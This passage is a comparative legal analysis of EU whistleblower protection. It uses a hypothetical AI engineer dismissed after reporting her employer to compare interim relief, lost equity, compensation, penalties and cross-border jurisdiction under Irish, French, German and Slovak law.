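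German courts rarely order an employer to keep paying an employee's full salary this way, because that would grant most of her claim before the trial. They usually grant only what she needs to get by, and they take unemployment benefit into account. An engineer who earned €12,500 a month could get a small part of that salary, or nothing.

Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 1985 that a dismissed employee who wins at first instance can normally demand to keep working until the appeals are over. Before that first judgment, the employer's interest in keeping her out normally prevails, unless the dismissal is obviously invalid. A dismissal in retaliation for a report is void, but a judge may not find it obviously invalid if the company blames missed deadlines. It is unclear whether the presumption of retaliation could make the invalidity obvious.

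A works council, the body that represents employees within a German company, can sometimes close this gap. If it objects to an ordinary dismissal in time and on one of the statutory grounds, an employee who sues can demand to keep working after her notice period ends. But those grounds mostly concern whether the company could have employed her elsewhere, and a young AI developer may not have a works council.

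The Government Accountability Project's score of zero for Germany is therefore too harsh for the law as a whole, but about right for the months before the first judgment.

### Slovakia's prior-consent rule

In Ireland, France and Germany, the employer acts first and the whistleblower then has to go to court. Under Slovakia's 2019 whistleblower law, an employer needs the consent of the Whistleblower Protection Office before it takes an employment measure without the agreement of someone to whom the authorities have granted protected status. Otherwise, the measure is invalid. To get consent, the employer has to convince the office that the measure is unrelated to the report.

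If the engineer worked in Bratislava and had this status, the company could not have dismissed her in month 24 without first justifying the dismissal to the office. It probably would not have needed the office's consent for the poor rating, because a rating does not itself change her employment. A whistleblower without protected status can ask the office to suspend a measure for a limited time while she applies to a court for an injunction.

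This rule protects a whistleblower's income better than a lawsuit because she never loses her salary. It also comes close to the protected status from the moment of the report that some NEIWA members propose. Its main drawback is that employers with honest reasons for a dismissal have to wait for permission. An AI developer that suspects an engineer of copying model weights cannot wait weeks before it acts, but it could block her access to the weights at once and then ask for consent to dismiss her.

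The rule also depends on the office staying independent of the government, which is itself a large employer. In late 2025 the Slovak government planned to dismantle the office. The plan alarmed EU institutions and civil society, and the Constitutional Court suspended it pending a full review, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Roundup of Updates December 2025* (2025). The government had reversed course by April 2026, and the Whistleblowing Monitor links the reversal to EU enforcement and the court's suspension.

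### The engineer's 18 months

In each of the three cities, the engineer needs to keep her salary, her share units and her place in the field through the 18 months. Suppose that in Munich she wins in the labour court after six months and the company's appeal takes another 12.

| What she would have had | Dublin | Paris | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €225,000 | All of it, if she applies in time | All of it if the judge orders her back to work; otherwise perhaps an advance for living expenses | €150,000, for the 12 months of the appeal |
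| 1,200 units worth €240,000 | Arguable | Arguable, and easier if she is back at work | Arguable for 800 units, worth €160,000 |
| Access to her work | Only if the company agrees | Yes, if the judge orders reinstatement | During the appeal, with exceptions |

Her salary is safest in Dublin, where the judge must set the amount the company pays for each normal pay period. The Irish rules do not require her to repay the money if she ultimately loses. Outer Temple Chambers' *Interim Relief in the Employment Tribunal* (2020) explains that employers cannot recover these payments under the very similar British procedure. A company could therefore pay €225,000 to someone who did no work and whose claim then failed, though the judge can change or end the order if circumstances change.

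None of the three systems clearly protects the vesting, which is worth slightly more than the salary. The best argument for protecting it comes from the Irish wording "any other benefit derived from the employment". Her units vest because she stays employed, and the order treats her contract as continuing from the day of her dismissal, so the instalments should arguably keep vesting. The company could reply that the units come from its American parent's share plan, which requires active work.

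British tribunals apply almost the same words. In *Mohammed Khan v Elutions Ltd* (November 2025), an employment tribunal continued a dismissed employee's contract for pay and any other benefit. The order in *Mr R Moura de Araujo Faria v Lycamobile UK Limited* (2020) covered private medical insurance, which the employer could provide only if an outside insurer agreed, and the judge let either side return to the tribunal within 14 days if the insurer refused. An Irish judge could handle a reluctant parent company in the same way. These British decisions do not bind Irish courts, and neither order dealt with shares, so the engineer should ask the judge to mention vesting expressly.

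A judge who is unwilling to give shares to someone who might lose her case could instead order the company to keep all 1,600 unvested units, worth €320,000, in reserve until the judgment. This would cost the company very little, and the engineer would not have to argue later about how to replace cancelled units.

### Reinstatement in security-sensitive teams

Only reinstatement, not money or units, would restore the engineer's access to unreleased models, and 18 months without that access would hurt her career. But AI developers could object that she would be working with unreleased models, and perhaps near the weights, while suing the company. The company might fear that she would collect more documents for her case, and her colleagues might stop speaking freely in front of her. A court also could not undo the damage if model weights leaked.

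Irish and British law already allow for this objection, since any employer can refuse to take a dismissed employee back as long as it pays her. In June 2026 a British tribunal found that a dismissed employee was likely to win, but his employer would not take him back, so the tribunal turned to continuing his employment on paper (Employment Tribunals' *Mr D Marajh v 3CHA Ltd* (2026)). However, employers with nothing to protect can also refuse. By paying €12,500 a month, a large AI developer could keep a whistleblower away from its models for the whole case, and her former colleagues would notice that she disappeared after reporting.

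Paid leave has the same weakness. Lifeline offered to keep one of its two employees on gardening leave and to bring the other back as a paramedic, a job he had not done since 2002. Mondaq's *first injunction granted under protected disclosures legislation* reports that the court held both employees had reasonably refused these offers. In the Sims case, the leave itself was the alleged retaliation. A company should therefore not be able to impose paid leave on a whistleblower just by citing security.

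It would be fairer to make the company show a specific risk. Her protected report would not count as one, but a record of her downloading thousands of unrelated files would. If the company shows such a risk, the judge could order paid leave with continued vesting. Otherwise, she could return to her team, or to work that doesn't involve the weights, such as testing models the company has already released. French law is close to this, because courts there normally excuse an employer from an ordered reinstatement only if it is impossible, and distrust alone is unlikely to be enough. The German ruling of 1985 leaves room for exceptions based on the employee's position, which a developer would invoke.

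Reinstatement is also much easier before a dismissal. When the company took the engineer off her project in month 23, she still had her accounts and her colleagues, and a judge would only have had to order the company to put her back on it. In Dublin she could have applied within 21 days of the move, and in Paris she could have used urgent proceedings. In Munich her chances would have been lower, because German courts are reluctant to block a transfer before the main hearing. But applying then would confirm to the company that she was the source of the report, so it makes most sense if her managers already know.

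## Lost equity, compensation and penalties

An interim order can at best preserve the engineer's units until the judgment. If she wins, the court still has to decide whether she keeps the 1,600 units that had vested and what she gets for the 1,600 that had not. Whether anyone pays a penalty is a separate question.

### How AI developers pay in equity

Private AI developers usually pay staff in one of four forms of equity:

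- **Options** give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An option to buy at €120 is worth €80 once the share reaches €200, and nothing if the share stays below €120.
- **Share units**, which the engineer holds, keep some worth even if the price falls.
- **Profit units** give a stake in the value a company gains after the grant. OpenAI paid its staff in a version of these for years.
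- **Virtual options** are promises of cash equal to the gain on a real option. The holder never becomes a shareholder.

What employees keep when they leave depends on the terms of their equity plan. In *10 AZR 67/24* (2025), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) quotes one company's plan for virtual options. A quarter of the options vested after a year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Even vested options paid out only if someone bought the company or it went public. Unvested options lapsed when the holder left for any reason, including death.

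Option holders who resigned or were dismissed for misconduct, whom lawyers call "bad leavers", lost their vested options at once. Other leavers lost an eighth of theirs every three months, until none remained after two years.

Even a leaver who keeps her vested units can normally sell them only in the company's own share sales, as at OpenAI.

### Which losses Article 19 covers

| Loss | Nearest entries in Article 19 | The company's likely answer |
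|---|---|---|
| Vested units cancelled | Financial penalty; financial loss | The plan does this to every bad leaver |
| Unvested units lost through dismissal | Dismissal; loss of income | She had not earned them yet |
| Yearly grant withheld | Unfair treatment; loss of income | Grants are voluntary |
| Exclusion from a share sale | Unfair treatment; financial loss | She still owns her units |

Cancelling vested units fits Article 19 most easily. The article lists financial loss separately from financial penalties, so the engineer doesn't have to show that the company meant to punish her. The company could again argue that it treats every leaver alike. But if it made her a bad leaver by dismissing her in retaliation, the cancellation is part of the damage from that dismissal. The defence is weaker still if the plan lets the company choose whose units to cancel, as OpenAI's did, because the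 company then has to justify each choice.

Article 19 expressly names loss of income, which can include income the whistleblower had not yet earned, such as next year's salary or her unvested units. The company is right that she had not earned the units, but the dispute is over how many would have vested and at what price.

A withheld yearly grant costs her less than its face value. Suppose the company gives each of her colleagues 800 new units, worth €160,000, and skips her just before the dismissal. The units would vest over four years at 50 a quarter, so by a judgment 18 months later she would have had 300 of them, worth €60,000 at €200 each.

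Exclusion from a share sale is the hardest loss to price. Suppose former staff may sell at €200 a unit and the company excludes only the engineer, who could have sold 1,600 units for €320,000. If the price has fallen to €150 by the time of the judgment, she has lost €80,000. If it has risen to €300, her units are worth €160,000 more than she would have received in the sale, and the company will argue that the exclusion benefited her. Either way, she went without €320,000 in cash while she had no salary. A court could treat the exclusion itself as the detriment, since Article 19 bans disadvantageous treatment whether or not it causes a financial loss.

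### The German ruling on vested options

For vested equity, ordinary German employment law may protect the engineer better than whistleblower law does. In the case before the Bundesarbeitsgericht, which did not involve whistleblowing, a customer manager resigned in 2020, 15 months after his grant date, when 31.25 per cent of his virtual options had vested. The company told him the options had lapsed, and two courts in Munich agreed.

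On 19 March 2025 the Federal Labour Court reversed those decisions. The grant letter described the options purely as an incentive for the future, but the plan paused vesting during unpaid leave. Employees therefore built up options only while they were earning a salary, and the judges concluded that vested options were partly pay for work already done. Under the German Civil Code, an employer owes the agreed pay once the employee has done the work, and cannot make that pay depend on a further condition, such as the employee staying at the company.

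The judges also objected that the clause made resigning too expensive, since an employee might have to stay for up to 15 years to protect his options. The clause even applied to people who resigned because the company had broken their contract.

The court also struck down the slower schedule, which cancelled in two years what an employee had taken four years to earn. The court knew of no evidence that a departing employee's contribution to a company's value fades twice as fast as it builds up.

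The company had argued that options are only a chance of earning something, so an employee who leaves loses no actual pay. The court had accepted much of that argument in 2008 but now abandoned its earlier view.

An engineer in Munich could use this reasoning without proving that she made a report, had reasonable grounds for it, or faced retaliation, and so could a colleague who never reported anything. The company cannot defend itself by showing duly justified grounds for applying the clause, because the question is whether the clause itself is fair.

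German courts also refuse to narrow an unfair standard clause to make it lawful. The clause struck down in 2025 covered both resignation and dismissal for misconduct. If the engineer's plan puts both into one provision, she can argue that the whole provision is invalid, even if the company proves misconduct. A better-drafted plan would separate them, and a rule limited to gross misconduct might survive, though the court did not have to decide that.

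The reasoning is also relevant to plans that cancel vested units unless a departing employee promises never to criticise the company. If earned pay cannot depend on staying, it is hard to see why it could depend on such a promise.

The ruling has limits, though. It applies to standard terms, so a clause that an executive actually negotiated would face a much lighter check. The employee did not contest the loss of his unvested options. Vested options may still lapse over time, provided the employee keeps them for at least as long as he took to earn them.

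Under that last limit, the engineer could lose much of her equity if her plan had such a schedule. She earned her 1,600 units over two years. If they lapsed evenly over the next two, 1,200 would be gone by a judgment 18 months after she left. She would avoid this loss if the court found her dismissal void, because her employment would never have ended and the lapse period would not have started. She also has a stronger case for keeping her share units than the manager had for keeping options, which paid nothing until a future sale of the company.

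Another ruling eight days later addressed how equity affects compensation for a non-compete clause. In Germany, a company that enforces such a clause must pay the former employee at least half of her previous pay. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 63/24* (2025) holds that gains from virtual options count as part of that previous pay if she exercised them while still employed. By analogy, a year's non-compete would cost the engineer's company at least €155,000 if her €160,000 of yearly vesting counted, and €75,000 if it did not.

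### French and Irish law on lost equity

French courts have been more favorable to companies that allege misconduct. In 2009 the Cour de cassation held that a plan may cancel stock options after a dismissal for gross misconduct without violating the French ban on fining employees. An engineer in Paris would do better to challenge the dismissal itself, because in 2004 the same court held that an employee dismissed without a valid reason could claim damages for the options he could no longer exercise.

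The nearest Irish precedent is *Finnegan v J & E Davy* (2007), in which a stockbroking firm held back part of an employee's bonuses and refused to pay it when he left for a competitor. The High Court found this an unreasonable restraint of trade. The ruling helps people who want to leave for a rival, but not an engineer whom the company has pushed out. In Ireland she would have to rely on the wording of the plan and on the Protected Disclosures Act, so German law is clearly the best of the three for keeping vested units.

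### What "full compensation" means

Article 21(8) of the Directive requires "remedies and full compensation" for damage, "in accordance with national law". A state could read that last phrase as letting it keep its existing limits on compensation. The engineer would read it as letting states choose the procedure but not the amount, because compensation that doesn't cover all the damage is not full.

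The recitals support a whistleblower's claim for compensation. Recital 94 lists reinstatement and compensation for lost wages, future loss of income, legal expenses, medical costs, and pain and suffering. Under recital 95, compensation should be real, effective and dissuasive.

She could also rely on *Marshall* (1993), a sex discrimination case in which a British tribunal had assessed a woman's loss at £19,405, including interest, but national law capped compensation at £6,250. The Court of Justice held that where a state chooses compensation as the remedy, it must make good the actual loss in full, so a fixed upper limit was unlawful. A company would stress the words "in accordance with national law", which the directive in that case did not contain. Still, it would be odd if the Whistleblower Directive, which expressly requires full compensation, guaranteed less than a directive that did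 not.

In the Government Accountability Project's study, half the available marks for compensation went unearned.

| What national law must provide | Full marks | Half marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation overall | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Compensation for financial loss | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Compensation for non-financial harm | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Return to the job or former status | 7 | 5 | 15 |

France is one of seven states with full marks on this standard. Ireland gets half marks, and Germany and Belgium get none, although Belgium ranks third across all 20 standards.

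Transparency International counts more states with full compensation than the 6 that received full marks from the Government Accountability Project. Its *How well do EU countries protect whistleblowers* (2023) found that 7 of 20 national laws did not ensure full compensation, and that another 5 did not offer reinstatement. Its later review of all 27 states found that 19 guarantee full financial compensation, and that 11 of those also guarantee remedies such as reinstatement.

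The two organisations probably disagree about what counts as a guarantee. The Government Accountability Project criticises several states for leaving remedies in their general labour or civil codes, where whistleblowers may not find them. That is a fair criticism of a statute, but a claimant with a lawyer can learn little from it about how much she can recover. The German, French and Irish rules show the difference between how easy a remedy is to find and how much it provides.

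| | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the award | Five years' pay | None for retaliatory dismissal; at least six months' pay | None on damages |
| Non-financial harm | Not for dismissal, but possible for other retaliation | Yes | Only under general law, in serious cases |
| Getting the job back | The tribunal can order it | Yes, unless impossible | Yes, because the dismissal is void |
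| The winner's legal fees | She normally pays her own | The judge can award a contribution | She pays her own in the first court |

Germany's score of zero is harsh on financial loss, because Section 37 of the Whistleblower Protection Act requires whoever retaliates to pay for the resulting damage, with no upper limit, and an employee whose dismissal is void is entitled to her job and back pay. The score is fairer on non-financial harm. The version of the Act that the Bundestag passed in December 2022 included compensation for such harm, but the compromise that became law in 2023 dropped it. To be compensated for non-financial harm, an engineer in Munich ostracised for a year would have to show an injury to her health or a serious attack on her personal rights.

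German employees also rarely get what the law offers them, because most dismissal cases settle. Settlement talks commonly start from half a month's pay for each year of service. For the engineer, after two years, that would be €12,500, or one month's salary. That figure is irrelevant to her case because the formula leaves out her units and the ban on retaliation.

Under French law, her compensation depends on whether she proves retaliation. If the judge finds only that the company had no valid reason to dismiss her, a statutory scale caps compensation for an employee with two years' service at three and a half months' pay, or €43,750 in her case. If the dismissal was retaliation, it is void and the scale does not apply.

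### What courts have awarded

Published awards are much smaller than the sums at stake for the engineer. Transparency International describes an Irish case from 2023 in which a massage therapist refused to provide "sexual services", reported her employers and lost her job. She won €91,000, which was five years' pay and the most that Irish law allows. Transparency International calls the award unprecedented and says it went far beyond the usual compensation for financial loss.

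Two awards by the European Court of Human Rights give some idea of how much compensation non-financial harm might bring. The Court ordered Germany to pay €10,000 to Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse who lost her job after reporting poor care in a home for the elderly, and Luxembourg to pay €15,000 to Raphaël Halet. Both awards were against states for violating freedom of expression, not against employers under the Directive. Either sum would be about one month of the engineer's salary.

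Nowers reports that some whistleblowers lose money even when they win, because courts often award legal costs below market rates. Recital 94 of the Directive counts legal expenses as part of the damage, but the Government Accountability Project gives Ireland and Germany no marks for covering them and France only half marks.

### Valuing the engineer's units

Suppose the engineer wins 18 months after her dismissal, and the unit price has risen from €200 to €300 in that time. Each block of 1,600 units was worth €320,000 when she left and is now worth €480,000.

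If the company cancelled her vested units, she should ask for them to be restored. A court that orders this doesn't have to set a price, and her units rise and fall in value like her colleagues'. This suits German law, which normally prefers restoring the previous situation to paying money. If the company can no longer restore the units, the choice of valuation date is worth €160,000 to her. Interest would not make up the difference, since 18 months at 5 per cent a year on €320,000 comes to €24,000.

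The unvested units raise another question, because nobody knows how long she would have stayed.

| Time she would have stayed after month 24 | Units that would have vested | Value at €200 | Value at €300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 800 | €160,000 | €240,000 |
| 18 months, until the judgment | 1,200 | €240,000 | €360,000 |
| 24 months, until the grant ran out | 1,600 | €320,000 | €480,000 |

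The company could therefore owe €160,000 or €480,000 for the same retaliation, depending on two assumptions. It will argue that she would have left early anyway, because AI engineers change jobs often and she was unhappy enough to go to a regulator. She can answer that the company's own figures show how long people in her grade usually stay, and that leaving early would have cost her €40,000 a quarter at the old share price. Any unhappiness the company caused by retaliating should not count against her.

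French courts often compensate a lost chance in proportion to its probability, so a judge need not pick a single date on which the employee would have left. If the judge thought it 70 per cent likely that she would have stayed for the full two years, and ignored the possibility that she would have stayed for only part of that time, the employee would get 70 per cent of €480,000, or €336,000.

Another method uses the share price on the day each instalment would have vested. If the price had climbed evenly over the 18 months, the six missed instalments would come to €310,000, between the €240,000 and €360,000 in the table. This method suits an employee who could have sold her shares as she received them. At a private company that had held no share sale, she would still own the shares at the judgment, so the price on that day better measures what she lost.

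She cannot fairly insist on valuing the shares at the judgment date only when the price has risen. If it had fallen to €100, the full block would be worth €160,000, half its value at dismissal. A rule fixed in advance is fairer to both sides than letting either choose the date afterwards, though a court might reasonably make an exception if she could show that she would have sold in an earlier share sale.

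The Irish limit of five years' salary, €750,000 in her case, affects only the larger versions of her claim. If the tribunal accepts that she would have stayed for two more years and finds no other earnings to deduct, she has lost €300,000 in salary and €480,000 in units. The limit would cut €30,000 from that €780,000 total. If the company also cancelled her vested units, the total would be €1.26 million and the limit would cut €510,000.

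She can reduce that risk by arguing that her yearly €160,000 of units is part of her pay, which would raise the limit to €1.55 million. She can also claim the vested units separately, as something the company already owes her under the plan, so that they don't count towards the limit on compensation for dismissal. The German court's view that vested options are pay for past work would also help her in Dublin, although it doesn't bind an Irish tribunal.

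In Munich, what happens to her units depends on whether she chooses the job or a payoff. If she goes back, her employment never ended, and she can argue that 1,200 units vested while the case was running. If she finds it intolerable to return, a court can end her employment and award her a payment, normally up to 12 months' pay. The court backdates the end to when her notice would have run out, so she would lose her salary after that date and have to claim the missing units as damages. The payment could be far smaller than the salary and units she gave up.

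### Penalties under Article 23

Unlike compensation, which goes to the engineer, a penalty normally goes to the state. Article 23 requires penalties that apply to "natural or legal persons", so an authority can punish the manager who lowered her rating as well as the company. A recruiter at another developer could also face a penalty if a court accepted that refusing to hire her was retaliation.

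| Maximum fine | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | €250,000 | €45,000 for a person, €225,000 for a company | €50,000 for a person, €500,000 for a company |
| Hindering a report | €250,000 | €15,000 for a person, €75,000 for a company | As for retaliation |
| Vexatious lawsuit | €250,000 | €60,000 | Only if it counts as retaliation |
| Revealing identity on purpose | €75,000 | €30,000 for a person, €150,000 for a company | As for retaliation |

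Irish and French courts can also imprison individuals for some of these offences. The French penalty for retaliation comes from the criminal law on discrimination, which covers acts such as dismissal and refusal to hire.

*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) examines how the laws work in practice and concludes that enforcement bodies struggle to impose meaningful sanctions. According to Nowers, who contributed to the report, penalties across the EU range from €15 to €1 million, but authorities rarely impose them and tend to set them low when they do.

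Spain's penalties are at the upper end. Compliance Week's *Wirecard whistleblower laments EU speak-up protection inconsistencies* reports that Spanish authorities can fine an organisation up to €1 million and bar it from public contracts for three years. In the article, Pav Gill, who exposed the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, contrasts this with a German limit of €50,000, but that limit applies to individuals, not companies. An AI developer that sells to governments could lose far more from the ban than from the fine.

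Some states do not punish all four violations. Transparency International counted nine that leave out at least one form of retaliation, obstruction or breach of confidentiality. The Government Accountability Project found that 22 states clearly make individuals liable, but it gave 11 states no marks for the deterrent effect of their sanctions, citing low maximum fines, rare enforcement and short time limits.

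### Whether the fines deter an AI developer

Suppose a company in Munich cancels the engineer's vested units, worth €320,000. If she never challenges the cancellation, the company keeps that amount. If she challenges it and wins, the company has to restore the units and might also pay the maximum fine of €500,000. Counting only money and leaving out legal costs, cancelling the units pays off as long as the chance of having to restore them and pay that fine is below 39 per cent. With a fine of €50,000, which is closer to what authorities seem to impose, the threshold rises to 86 per cent.

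Most companies do not reason this coldly, and a published judgment could drive away staff a developer badly wants to keep. But the calculation leaves out the company's strongest motive, which is to stop the report. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Against a possible fine of €15 million, frightening off witnesses would recover the cost of the largest German retaliation fine if it cut the risk of being fined under the AI Act by just over three percentage points. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the AI Act fine could reach €300 million, and a cut of about a sixth of a percentage point would be enough.

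A fine that rises with turnover would close much of this gap. Until states adopt one, compensation is likely to be the larger financial risk for companies whose staff hold valuable equity. In the engineer's case, 18 months' salary and the full block of unvested units at €300 total €705,000, which is more than the German maximum fine and nearly three times the Irish one. In the massage therapist's case, by contrast, the Irish maximum fine was well over twice her award.

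Fines on individuals work differently, because €50,000 is a lot of money for a manager even if it is trivial for the company. The threat is weaker if the company pays the fine or rewards him in some other way. It is strongest when he has to sign something, such as a form recording why he cut an engineer's rating two days after a regulator's letter arrived, and he might then refuse.

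## Contracts under foreign law and employers outside the EU

The sums that the engineer could win assume that an Irish, French or German court hears her claims and applies its own law. That is in doubt because the EU subsidiary employs her under a local contract, but its American parent granted her the 3,200 share units in a separate agreement. American technology groups often use separate agreements because staff want shares in the parent. Suppose the share agreement is governed by Delaware law and requires all disputes to go to an arbitrator in San Francisco. Other grants require disputes to go to a court in Delaware or California instead.

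How much of this holds depends on two EU regulations, neither of which needs transposition. Brussels I Recast (Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012) determines which court can hear a case, and Rome I (Regulation (EC) No 593/2008) determines which country's law governs a contract.

### Which court can hear the case

Under Article 21 of Brussels I Recast, an employee can sue her employer where she habitually works, even if it is based outside the EU. She can also sue an EU employer where it is based. The employer can normally sue her only in the country where she lives. Under Article 23, a contract can change these rules only if the parties agree after the dispute has arisen, or if it gives the employee extra courts to choose from. The Court of Justice applied this in *Mahamdia* (2012) to a driver at the Algerian embassy in Berlin, whose contract sent disputes to the Algerian courts. It held that such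 a clause could let him sue in Algeria as well, but could not stop him from suing in Germany.

The engineer can therefore sue the subsidiary where she works, whatever her contract provides. Suing the parent is harder because she has no employment contract with it.

The leading case is *ROI Land Investments Ltd. v. FD* (2022), which Germany's Federal Labour Court referred to the Court of Justice. A man in Germany had moved from a Canadian company to its Swiss subsidiary, and the parent had guaranteed what the subsidiary owed him. The subsidiary dismissed him, and a German court awarded him $442,500. According to *CJEU Rules that a “Patron Agreement” Can Extend the Notion of Employer* (2022), a post on EAPIL's blog about cross-border law, the subsidiary went bankrupt shortly afterwards. He then sued the parent in Germany.

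The Court held that a company can be an employer under Brussels I Recast without signing the employment contract. The test is whether the person worked for the company, under its direction, in return for pay. A guarantee alone does not establish this. University of Aberdeen's *Three's a Crowd* lists the factors the Court gave the German judges: the man had previously been under contract with the parent, his duties had stayed similar, and there was a causal link between the guarantee and his new job.

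On this test, the engineer needs evidence of who directed her work. Her case that the parent was also an employer is strong if a manager in San Francisco set her tasks, rated her and approved her dismissal, but weak if managers at the subsidiary did all of this and the parent only issued the units. She could still argue that she would not have taken the job without the grant, since the units that vest each year are worth more than her salary. The parent would answer that the Canadian company had itself once employed the man. EAPIL also warns that the ruling is hard to generalise because its facts are unusual.

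English courts went further when they were still bound by the EU rules. In *Samengo-Turner* (2007), a group of companies sued London insurance brokers in New York to recover bonuses, under agreements that chose the New York courts. The Court of Appeal treated the group company that provided the bonuses as an employer and ordered it to stop the New York proceedings. In *Petter v EMC* (2015), it did the same in a case very close to the engineer's, where an American parent wanted to cancel the share units of a manager at its British subsidiary after he left for a rival. Commenting on the EAPIL post, the legal scholar Adrian Briggs suggested that the Court of Justice may have vindicated this part of *Samengo-Turner*, though he called the rest of the judgment "dreadful". However, the Court of Justice looks at who directs the work, whereas the English judges looked at who provided the incentive.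 The Court of Justice did not adopt its adviser's proposal to count any company with a direct interest in the work as an employer, a test that almost every parent company would meet.

If the parent is not an employer, national rules decide whether a local court can hear the claim. Some are generous to claimants. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets a French claimant sue a foreign company in French courts, and Brussels I Recast extends that right to anyone who lives in France. But a valid clause choosing another court or an arbitrator usually overrides these rules, so the engineer would again have to contest the clause.

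### Which law governs her claims

The parties to an employment contract may choose Delaware law, but Article 8 of Rome I limits the effect of that choice. The judge first identifies the law that would have applied without it, normally the law of the place where the employee habitually works. The judge then applies the rules of that law that the parties cannot contract out of, wherever they protect the employee better than the chosen law does. The Court of Justice confirmed this method in *Gruber Logistics* (2021), a case about the pay of Romanian lorry drivers.

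Section 23 of the Irish Act, Article 12-1 of the French law and section 39 of the German Act stop people from signing away their whistleblower rights. Those rights are therefore the kind that Article 8 of the Rome I Regulation preserves when the parties to an employment contract choose foreign law. Even with a Delaware choice-of-law clause in her contract, the engineer would keep the reversed burden of proof and her right to compensation.

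Article 8 covers only individual employment contracts. If the grant is a separate commercial contract, its choice of Delaware law stands, and the engineer must rely on Article 9. That article lets a court apply its own country's "overriding mandatory provisions" regardless of the chosen law. These are rules the country considers crucial for safeguarding public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation.

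*Ingmar* (2000) is the employee's best precedent. A Californian company had ended its contract with a sales agent in Britain, and the contract specified Californian law. The Court of Justice held that the agent could still claim the payment that an EU directive guarantees to commercial agents, because he had worked in a member state. However, *Unamar* (2013) requires a judge to examine in detail whether the legislature regarded a rule as crucial. The parent company would argue that a rule about one employee's pay does not meet that standard.

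The Directive's waiver ban and immunity from liability probably apply even if the contract chooses foreign law, because they exist to help authorities enforce EU law, and a company could otherwise avoid them by adding one sentence to the contract. The argument is weaker for the rules on calculating compensation. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either question.

The engineer could also sue the parent for retaliation as a civil wrong instead of suing under the grant. A different regulation, Rome II, covers such claims and allows an advance choice of law only between businesses. The judge would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. The parent would reply that the claim is really about the grant and that Delaware law should govern both.

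### Whether the grant belongs to the employment contract

German and French courts have given different answers. In 2003 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that options granted by another company in the employer's group do not become part of the employment relationship, so the employee can normally claim them only from the company that granted them. In 2022 it applied similar reasoning to non-compete pay, holding that a parent's share units do not count toward that pay unless the employer itself promised them. Under that ruling, a year's non-compete would cost the engineer's employer €75,000 instead of €155,000.

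These decisions weaken the advantage that German law seemed to give her on vested equity. The 2025 ruling that vested options are pay for past work concerned options granted by the employer. For units from an American parent, she would first have to persuade a Munich judge that German law governs the grant. The exception for an employer's own promise could help her if the subsidiary's offer letter listed "3,200 share units" alongside her salary, because she could argue that the subsidiary owes them as well. The company would point to the acknowledgement, common in American grant agreements, that the award comes from the parent and is not part of the employee's pay.

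In France, the Cour de cassation held in 2005 that share options a parent company grants to a subsidiary's staff are an accessory to the employment contract, so the labour court can hear disputes about them. The decision settled which French court had jurisdiction and did not address a choice of foreign law, but it still gives an engineer in Paris a better starting point than an engineer in Munich has. An Irish judge would probably find the English cases more persuasive than the French or German ones, though they are not binding in Ireland.

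### The arbitration clause

Brussels I Recast does not cover arbitration, so its Article 23 cannot by itself defeat an arbitration clause. Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive fills that gap for whistleblowers because its waiver ban expressly includes pre-dispute arbitration agreements. The ban also applies to "any agreement" and does not require the employer to be a party, so it covers the grant even if the grant is not part of the employment contract.

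The parent could reply that Article 24 protects only the Directive's rights, so an arbitrator should still decide an ordinary dispute, such as whether 1,600 or 1,700 units had vested. That seems right. The parent could also argue that a dispute over units cancelled under the plan is ordinary. This argument is much less convincing if the cancellation followed a report, because the engineer would be claiming for retaliation, and citing a clause in the plan does not change the nature of her claim.

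National employment law often gives her a second argument against arbitration. Germany allows arbitration of employment disputes only under collective agreements for a few occupations, such as stage performers. In France, an employee can disregard an arbitration clause in an international employment contract and go to the labour court. The Irish Arbitration Act does not apply to agreements to arbitrate questions about employees' terms or pay. But a judge who regards the grant as a separate contract may not apply these rules, which would leave her only the argument from Article 24.

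A US arbitrator might disregard the Directive's protections. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in employment contracts, and the arbitrator would probably start from Delaware law. Meta obtained its order against Sarah Wynn-Williams in five days, so the engineer might have just as little time. The engineer could stay away, but the arbitrator can rule without her.

If the engineer takes part in the arbitration, she may lose the right to object to it, as Wynn-Williams did in California. EU law is more lenient, at least for consumers. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a Spanish mobile phone customer had gone through an arbitration without challenging the clause, and the Court of Justice held that a national court must still annul the award if the clause was unfair. The engineer is not a consumer, but the Court's reasoning that weaker parties often do not know their rights fits her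 too. Her safest course is probably to object in writing that the clause is void, say nothing on the merits, and sue at home immediately.

An Irish court might also order the parent to stop the arbitration, as the English court stopped EMC's lawsuit in Massachusetts. French and German courts rarely make such orders.

An award against her would be hard to enforce in Ireland, where she lives. Under the New York Convention, the treaty on foreign arbitration awards, a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy or concerns a matter that arbitrators cannot decide under its law. But the parent may not need to enforce the award there. It keeps the register of units, so an award in its favour would let it cancel hers in California.

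### Collecting from the parent

A judgment in the engineer's favour against the subsidiary takes effect across the EU without a separate approval procedure. In the United States, no treaty obliges a court to recognise it. State law decides, and both California and Delaware have adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments, which normally requires recognition but allows exceptions. Four features of that act matter to her:

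- It covers money. An order to restore 1,600 units is not a money judgment, so she would have to ask for recognition under looser general principles.
- The judgment must be final, which rules out interim orders for continued pay.
- The foreign court must have had jurisdiction over the parent by American standards. An office belonging to a subsidiary does not automatically count as the parent's.
- The American court may refuse if the foreign case went ahead contrary to an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere.

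The last point makes the arbitration clause relevant again. The engineer would argue that the clause was void and therefore not binding, but a Delaware judge might decide that question independently, and the clause was probably valid under Delaware law.

She could ask for the units, and for their value if the parent does not restore them by a set date, because a money judgment is easier to collect in America.

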